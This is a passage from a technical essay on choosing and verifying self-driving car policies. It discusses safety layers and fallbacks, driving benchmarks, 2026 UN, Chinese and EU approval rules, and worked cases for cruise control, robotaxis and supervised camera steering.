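The layer prevented 10 collisions and 18 more drives reached the goal, so at least eight of the extra successes came from drives that had previously failed without a collision. This policy was already fairly good. In another test, where a quadrotor flew through a tunnel of obstacles, the layer had to change 5,078 of 5,760 actions, which left the policy with little control over the vehicle.

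Too much caution can also keep the car from making progress. As Isele and colleagues trained a policy to keep a larger distance from other cars, it ran out of time at the junction more often. A larger penalty for timing out reduced the problem, but very large penalties disrupted learning. A penalty can't help if the safety check rejects nearly every action, because training the network doesn't change which actions the layer allows.

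### When stopping is not safe

The simplest fallback is to brake, but stopping on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. In the fallback proved by Prebet and colleagues, the car brakes only when the other car is ahead and accelerates when the other car is behind.

For instance, suppose the speed limit is 30 m/s, the protected car is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car behind it is travelling at 28 m/s. Both can accelerate at 2 m/s². The protected car needs five seconds to reach 30 m/s and covers 125 m. The other car can cover 149 m in that time, so accelerating is a safe fallback if the gap is more than 24 m. Braking would lead to a crash unless the driver behind also braked, which the model doesn't assume.

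The theorem covers only one other car. If one car is close ahead and another close behind, braking and accelerating may each be unsafe for some possible behaviour of those cars. The usual reply, that the law requires the driver behind to keep a safe distance, has the same weakness here as for fail-safe trajectories.

A safety layer, like the planner in the wall example, may also not look far enough ahead to stop in time. Kochdumper and colleagues' layer looked only 0.8 seconds ahead in the traffic scenarios, so the absence of collisions in 2,000 scenarios is a test result, not a guarantee. The true collision rate in similar traffic could still be as high as about 0.15%. To extend the guarantee beyond the 0.8-second horizon, they suggest adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a safe stop.

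The fallback can also keep the car moving. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier lane-changing system by Krasowski and others that masks any lane change that conflicts with the possible positions of other vehicles. If no option remains, adaptive cruise control takes over and the car follows the vehicle ahead. The system avoided all collisions in tests based on recorded motorway traffic.

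## Choosing between learned, planned and combined policies

A developer choosing a policy has to weigh how well it drives against how much of its behaviour can be verified. Driving quality is easier to compare, because public benchmarks test different policies on the same scenes.

### How each kind drives

In 2023 the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 on nuPlan in closed-loop tests, beating networks that imitated human drivers. The networks' weakness turned out to be imitation more than learning itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving with no human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). It beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. *CaRL*, another policy trained by reinforcement learning, scored about 91 on nuPlan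 the same year, slightly below PDM-Closed.

The 2026 results from *Mosaic* and from Look's replacement planners for UniAD show that planning still helps. These studies used different simulators and scoring rules, so all the policies can't be ranked by comparing their scores. Guan and colleagues criticize the whole field for the same problem. The main benchmarks also give the policy different tasks.

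| Benchmark | What the policy receives | What happens after it acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Exact positions of other road users, and a map | The car moves, and the others replay their recorded motion or follow a simple driver model | No perception errors |
| NAVSIM (original version) | Recorded sensor data | The car follows its plan for four seconds without new sensor data | Errors can't build up over several decisions |
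| Bench2Drive | Images from the CARLA simulator | Each action changes the next image | Artificial images and scripted traffic |
| WOD-E2E | Recorded images of rare situations | Nothing, because the score compares the plan with trajectories that human raters preferred | No closed loop |

An average score can also hide crashes. nuPlan gives zero to any 15-second scene in which the car causes a collision with another road user. An average of 93 over 100 scenes could therefore mean slightly imperfect driving in every scene, or perfect driving in 93 scenes and a crash in the other seven.

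Even a crash-free result would be weak evidence of safety. Dauner and colleagues' test set has 1,118 scenes, or about 4.7 hours of driving. By the rule of three, a policy that finished every scene without a crash could still crash in up to 0.27% of such scenes, or about once every hour and a half. Benchmarks are good for rejecting policies that drive badly, but the differences between the top few scores shouldn't decide which policy goes into a car.

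### What developers say they deploy

Several leading companies now use large learned models for much of the driving. They differ more in what happens between the network's output and the vehicle's controls.

Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a single foundation model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for its driverless cars, and that a separate validation layer in the car checks those trajectories. Mobileye keeps RSS separate from its planner, so the same limits apply however the planner reached its decision. In January 2026 NVIDIA described a Mercedes-Benz model in which an end-to-end network drives and a conventional system runs in parallel as a safeguard.

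According to Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, one end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. The notes don't mention a separate check on the network's output. Wayve also promotes an end-to-end network, which learns from driving data and needs no high-definition map.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and the software changes often. A verifier would most want to know whether a "validation layer" is a set-based check like Pek and Althoff's or a second neural network, and the descriptions leave this out. Only the set-based check would come with a proof. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when too little detail was published to compare them.

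### The case for each design

The best argument for planning first is that an engineer can work out what the policy will do in untested scenes. The difficulty is that in dense city traffic there may be no realistic assumptions about other road users that still let the car move.

Supporters of end-to-end policies argue that information is lost between modules. Guan and colleagues explain that a perception module may score well on detection metrics that hardly matter for planning, while the planner works with delayed or simplified data. For example, a cyclist who looks over one shoulder is probably about to turn. If perception passes on only a position, a size and a speed, the glance never reaches the planner. An end-to-end policy can learn to use it, because training adjusts the whole system to improve driving.

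If this reduces crashes, it matters more to people on the road than a proof does. But the developer has to know that it will, and for an end-to-end policy that knowledge comes almost entirely from testing. Guan and colleagues also concede that separate modules make failures easier to interpret.

In a combined design, a learned policy drives the car and a safety layer provides the safety guarantee. Kochdumper and colleagues' traffic tests showed that the layer needn't make the car too cautious, which is the usual objection. A harder problem is that the policy and the layer can fail together.

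Suppose a network proposes something dangerous once every 10,000 miles, and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the misses are independent of what caused the proposal, a dangerous action gets through every 10 million miles. Now suppose 1% of the dangerous proposals happen because the perception system failed to detect an object, and the layer relies on the same system. The layer passes all of those, so a dangerous action gets through about every 910,000 miles. Adding a second way of detecting objects would help if it fails in different situations from the first, whereas proving more about the layer's logic wouldn't.

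### What approval requires

The main regulations and standards call for a convincing argument from the manufacturer, backed mostly by tests and audits. None appears to require a formal proof, and none favours planned or learned policies by name.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a data recorder in the car and continuous monitoring after the car goes on sale.

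The draft regulation that NHTSA, the US regulator, put out for comment in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also requires a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and doesn't mandate any technology. In the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group similarly said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

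The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is close to the RSS claim. RSS expresses that idea as a formula, but the draft leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify the response time and braking limits. Two manufacturers could therefore both argue that they comply while keeping different distances.

The term "competent human driver" is just as open to interpretation. If competent drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, a fleet would need to drive about 590 million miles without a death to show that it matches them, compared with 294 million to show that it matches the average driver.

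The rules exist in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which belong to separate treaties. European authorities test and approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

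China's standard, GB 44721-2026, is mandatory and more specific. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their operational design domain. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Assessors review the company's safety processes and safety dossier, and a third party then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* gives the publication date as 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028.

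The Chinese standard also specifies a fallback for when the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over. The car must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and it must be able to change lanes to get there. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A safety layer that can only brake would not meet this requirement by itself, even if it were proven to prevent every collision with the car ahead.

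In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) limits each automated driving system to a defined operational design domain and requires tests of its overall behaviour in traffic scenarios. The EU also limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of European law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 removed this limit for automated valet parking, but not for robotaxis.

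Three industry standards help manufacturers build the safety argument. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. All three allow formal proofs as evidence but do not require them.

The rules on updating a driving policy may matter more to the choice of policy than the rules on proving how it behaves. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, treats every retrained network as a new system version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. It also rules out learning in the car while people drive it. Changing a planner creates a new version too, but the developer can often retest only the scenes that the change affects.

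### Uncertainty carried onto the road

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how these cars will behave. Regulators approve a car, watch how it performs in traffic, then adjust both the rules and the technology. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in an endless experiment. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) is more favourable to the UN rules but also describes them as a beginning rather than final validation of the technology. The UN group plans at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

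Eriksson is right that approval leaves the main question open. Given the mileage figures, approval could hardly settle it, because no manufacturer can drive hundreds of millions of miles with each software version before selling it. But regulators can control how many people are exposed while the evidence comes in.

The EU limit is a rough way of doing this. Suppose 1,500 cars each drive 50,000 miles in their first year, or 75 million miles in total. At the US death rate, we would expect about 0.8 deaths. A system ten times as dangerous would kill about eight people, which would be noticed early. If nobody died, the true rate could still be as high as 4 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly four times the US average. A year at the limit can therefore expose a very dangerous system, but lifting the limit after a year without deaths would mean doing so before the system had been shown to be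 safe.

### A selection procedure

The procedure below puts the questions that can rule out a design first, because they take less work than testing.

1. Write the specification, including the operational design domain and what other road users may do. Mark each property as one that needs a proof or one for which a measured failure rate is enough.
2. List what the policy has to know. If a few physical quantities are enough, a proof about a small network is realistic. If the policy needs camera images, it isn't.
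3. Look for a fallback that is safe everywhere in the domain. If there is none, narrow the domain before going any further.
4. Start with the simplest policy that could work, and replace it only if a closed-loop comparison shows a clear improvement.
5. Assign each property that needs a proof to a component that can carry one, and check whether that component depends on the same sensors and perception as the policy.
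6. Calculate how much testing the remaining properties need. If it is unaffordable, choose a design with fewer of them, or limit the number of cars.
7. Decide in advance what the developer will have to test again after an update.

Steps 2 and 5 depend on which kind of evidence each design allows.

| Property | Planned policy | Small network, few inputs | Network driving from images | Image network with safety layer |
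|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action is ready in time | Measured, with the old plan as a backup | Fixed number of operations | Measured; varies if the model writes text | Measured, with a fallback at the deadline |
| Steering and braking stay within set limits | Built in as a constraint | Proof | Proof only for narrow sets of images | Built into the layer |
| The car causes no collision, if perception and traffic assumptions hold | Proof | Proof for simple traffic, such as one lane | Tests | Proof about the layer |
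| The car settles at its target | Proof for some controllers | Proof for small systems | Tests | Tests, because the layer changes actions |
| Perception errors stay within a limit | Measured | Measured | Measured together with the driving | Measured |
| Overall crash rate | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Evidence that survives an update | Often most of it | None, but the proof may take only minutes to repeat | Very little | The proof about the layer |

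The last two columns differ only because of the layer, so a developer who has already chosen an image network gains a lot by adding one. The rows on perception and crash rate look almost the same for every design, so choosing a planner doesn't remove the need for measurement.

### Highway cruise control with a small network

Car following is the easiest case. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues find that it usually needs only a few physical quantities, such as the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the gap between them. A verifier can cover every combination of these.

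Step 4 is to decide whether a network is necessary, since the cruise-control formula described at the start may be sufficient. With k₁ = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 s, raising the formula's other gain, k₂, from 0.2 to 0.52 is enough to damp disturbances along a line of cars, if sensor delay is ignored. A network has to offer a further benefit, such as smoother driving or lower fuel use.

If it does, the best choice is a small network inside a proved control envelope, with braking as the backup. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control proof took about two minutes, so the developer can repeat such a proof after every retraining. The proof must use the car's real braking limits and decision times.

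Cut-ins need separate treatment. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, another car moves in 10 m ahead at 28 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The envelope from the highway study requires a gap of more than 11.6 m, so the proof no longer applies, whatever the network does. The developer should make the car brake in this situation and measure how often braking prevents a collision. Damping also needs its own test, since a network that never hits the car ahead can still amplify slowdowns for the cars behind it.

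All this supports using cruise control as driver assistance, with a person steering and watching the road, but not as a Level 3 system in China. The new standard has extra requirements for Level 3 on expressways, which IGARR's *China* (2026) lists as a separate annex, and a network that controls only speed can't change lanes to reach the roadside.

### An urban robotaxi

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and a short list of numbers can't describe the cyclists, roadworks and hand signals it meets. Step 2 therefore rules out a proof about the whole policy. A purely planned policy would still depend on learned perception and need rules for a huge variety of situations. A combined design is best here, with a learned policy for the driving, a verified layer that enforces the collision rules, and at least one independent way of detecting obstacles.

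The layer has to be precise enough for city traffic. On Pek and Althoff's recorded route, 54 of 6,157 checks failed without justification. At that rate, a taxi driving ten hours a day would spend about five minutes a day on fallback manoeuvres it didn't need. Adding right-of-way rules would remove 33 of the 54 failures and cut this to about two minutes, but the developer would have to justify trusting other drivers to give way. Some of the unnecessary manoeuvres would be hard to notice, but in others the taxi would brake suddenly in front of a following car.

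A stop isn't always safe. China's standard requires a Level 4 car to choose whether to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The fallback therefore needs its own planner and a proof that covers more than braking.

The measured part of the argument can start with injuries, since they are far more common than deaths. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better. A hundred taxis that each drive 150 miles a day would cover that distance in 53 days. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a 59% chance of doing so without an injury crash, and if it had one, it could still show that it does better by driving more miles. A fleet this size would drive too few miles to make the same comparison for deaths, so the developer should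 expand it in stages and avoid major software updates between stages. Otherwise, the miles from one stage would be weak evidence about the safety of the software in the next.

### Camera-based steering with a supervising driver

In this case a network steers from camera images while a person watches the road and remains responsible. These systems are already common. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that 70.5% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had combined driver assistance, which helps with both steering and speed.

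They also fall under different rules. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes a separate Chinese standard that takes effect in January 2027 and includes user training. In Europe, UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, and a Commission text on EUR-Lex is intended to let manufacturers sell cars with such systems in unlimited numbers. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objects that a committee could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on a single national approval.

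A driver who serves as the fallback may not have time to act. Ghalan and colleagues' drift formula gives a maximum steering error of 0.14° for the car to stay in its lane at 60 mph, assuming their car and lane width and a driver who reacts in 1.5 s. A limiter can't hold the steering within 0.14° of straight ahead, because a bend with a radius of 500 m needs 0.34°. If the limiter allows 0.34° and the network applies it on a straight road, the car leaves its lane in just under a second.

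Human supervision alone therefore can't show that the car is safe at this speed. The developer should add a lane check that uses a map or a separate detector instead of the steering network, and limit how far the steering may depart from the lane's actual curve. The developer can prove that the checker enforces this limit if the checker's own errors are bounded. Lower speeds also help a great deal, because the permitted steering error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, and would be 0.57° at 30 mph.

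The network is hard to verify, so evidence that it is safe has to come from drives in every condition where the driver can switch it on, with a record of each time the driver takes over. That record can't show that a driverless version would be safe. If the network makes a dangerous error every million miles and drivers catch 99 out of 100, the supervised car has one uncaught error every 100 million miles, while a driverless version would have 100 over the same distance.
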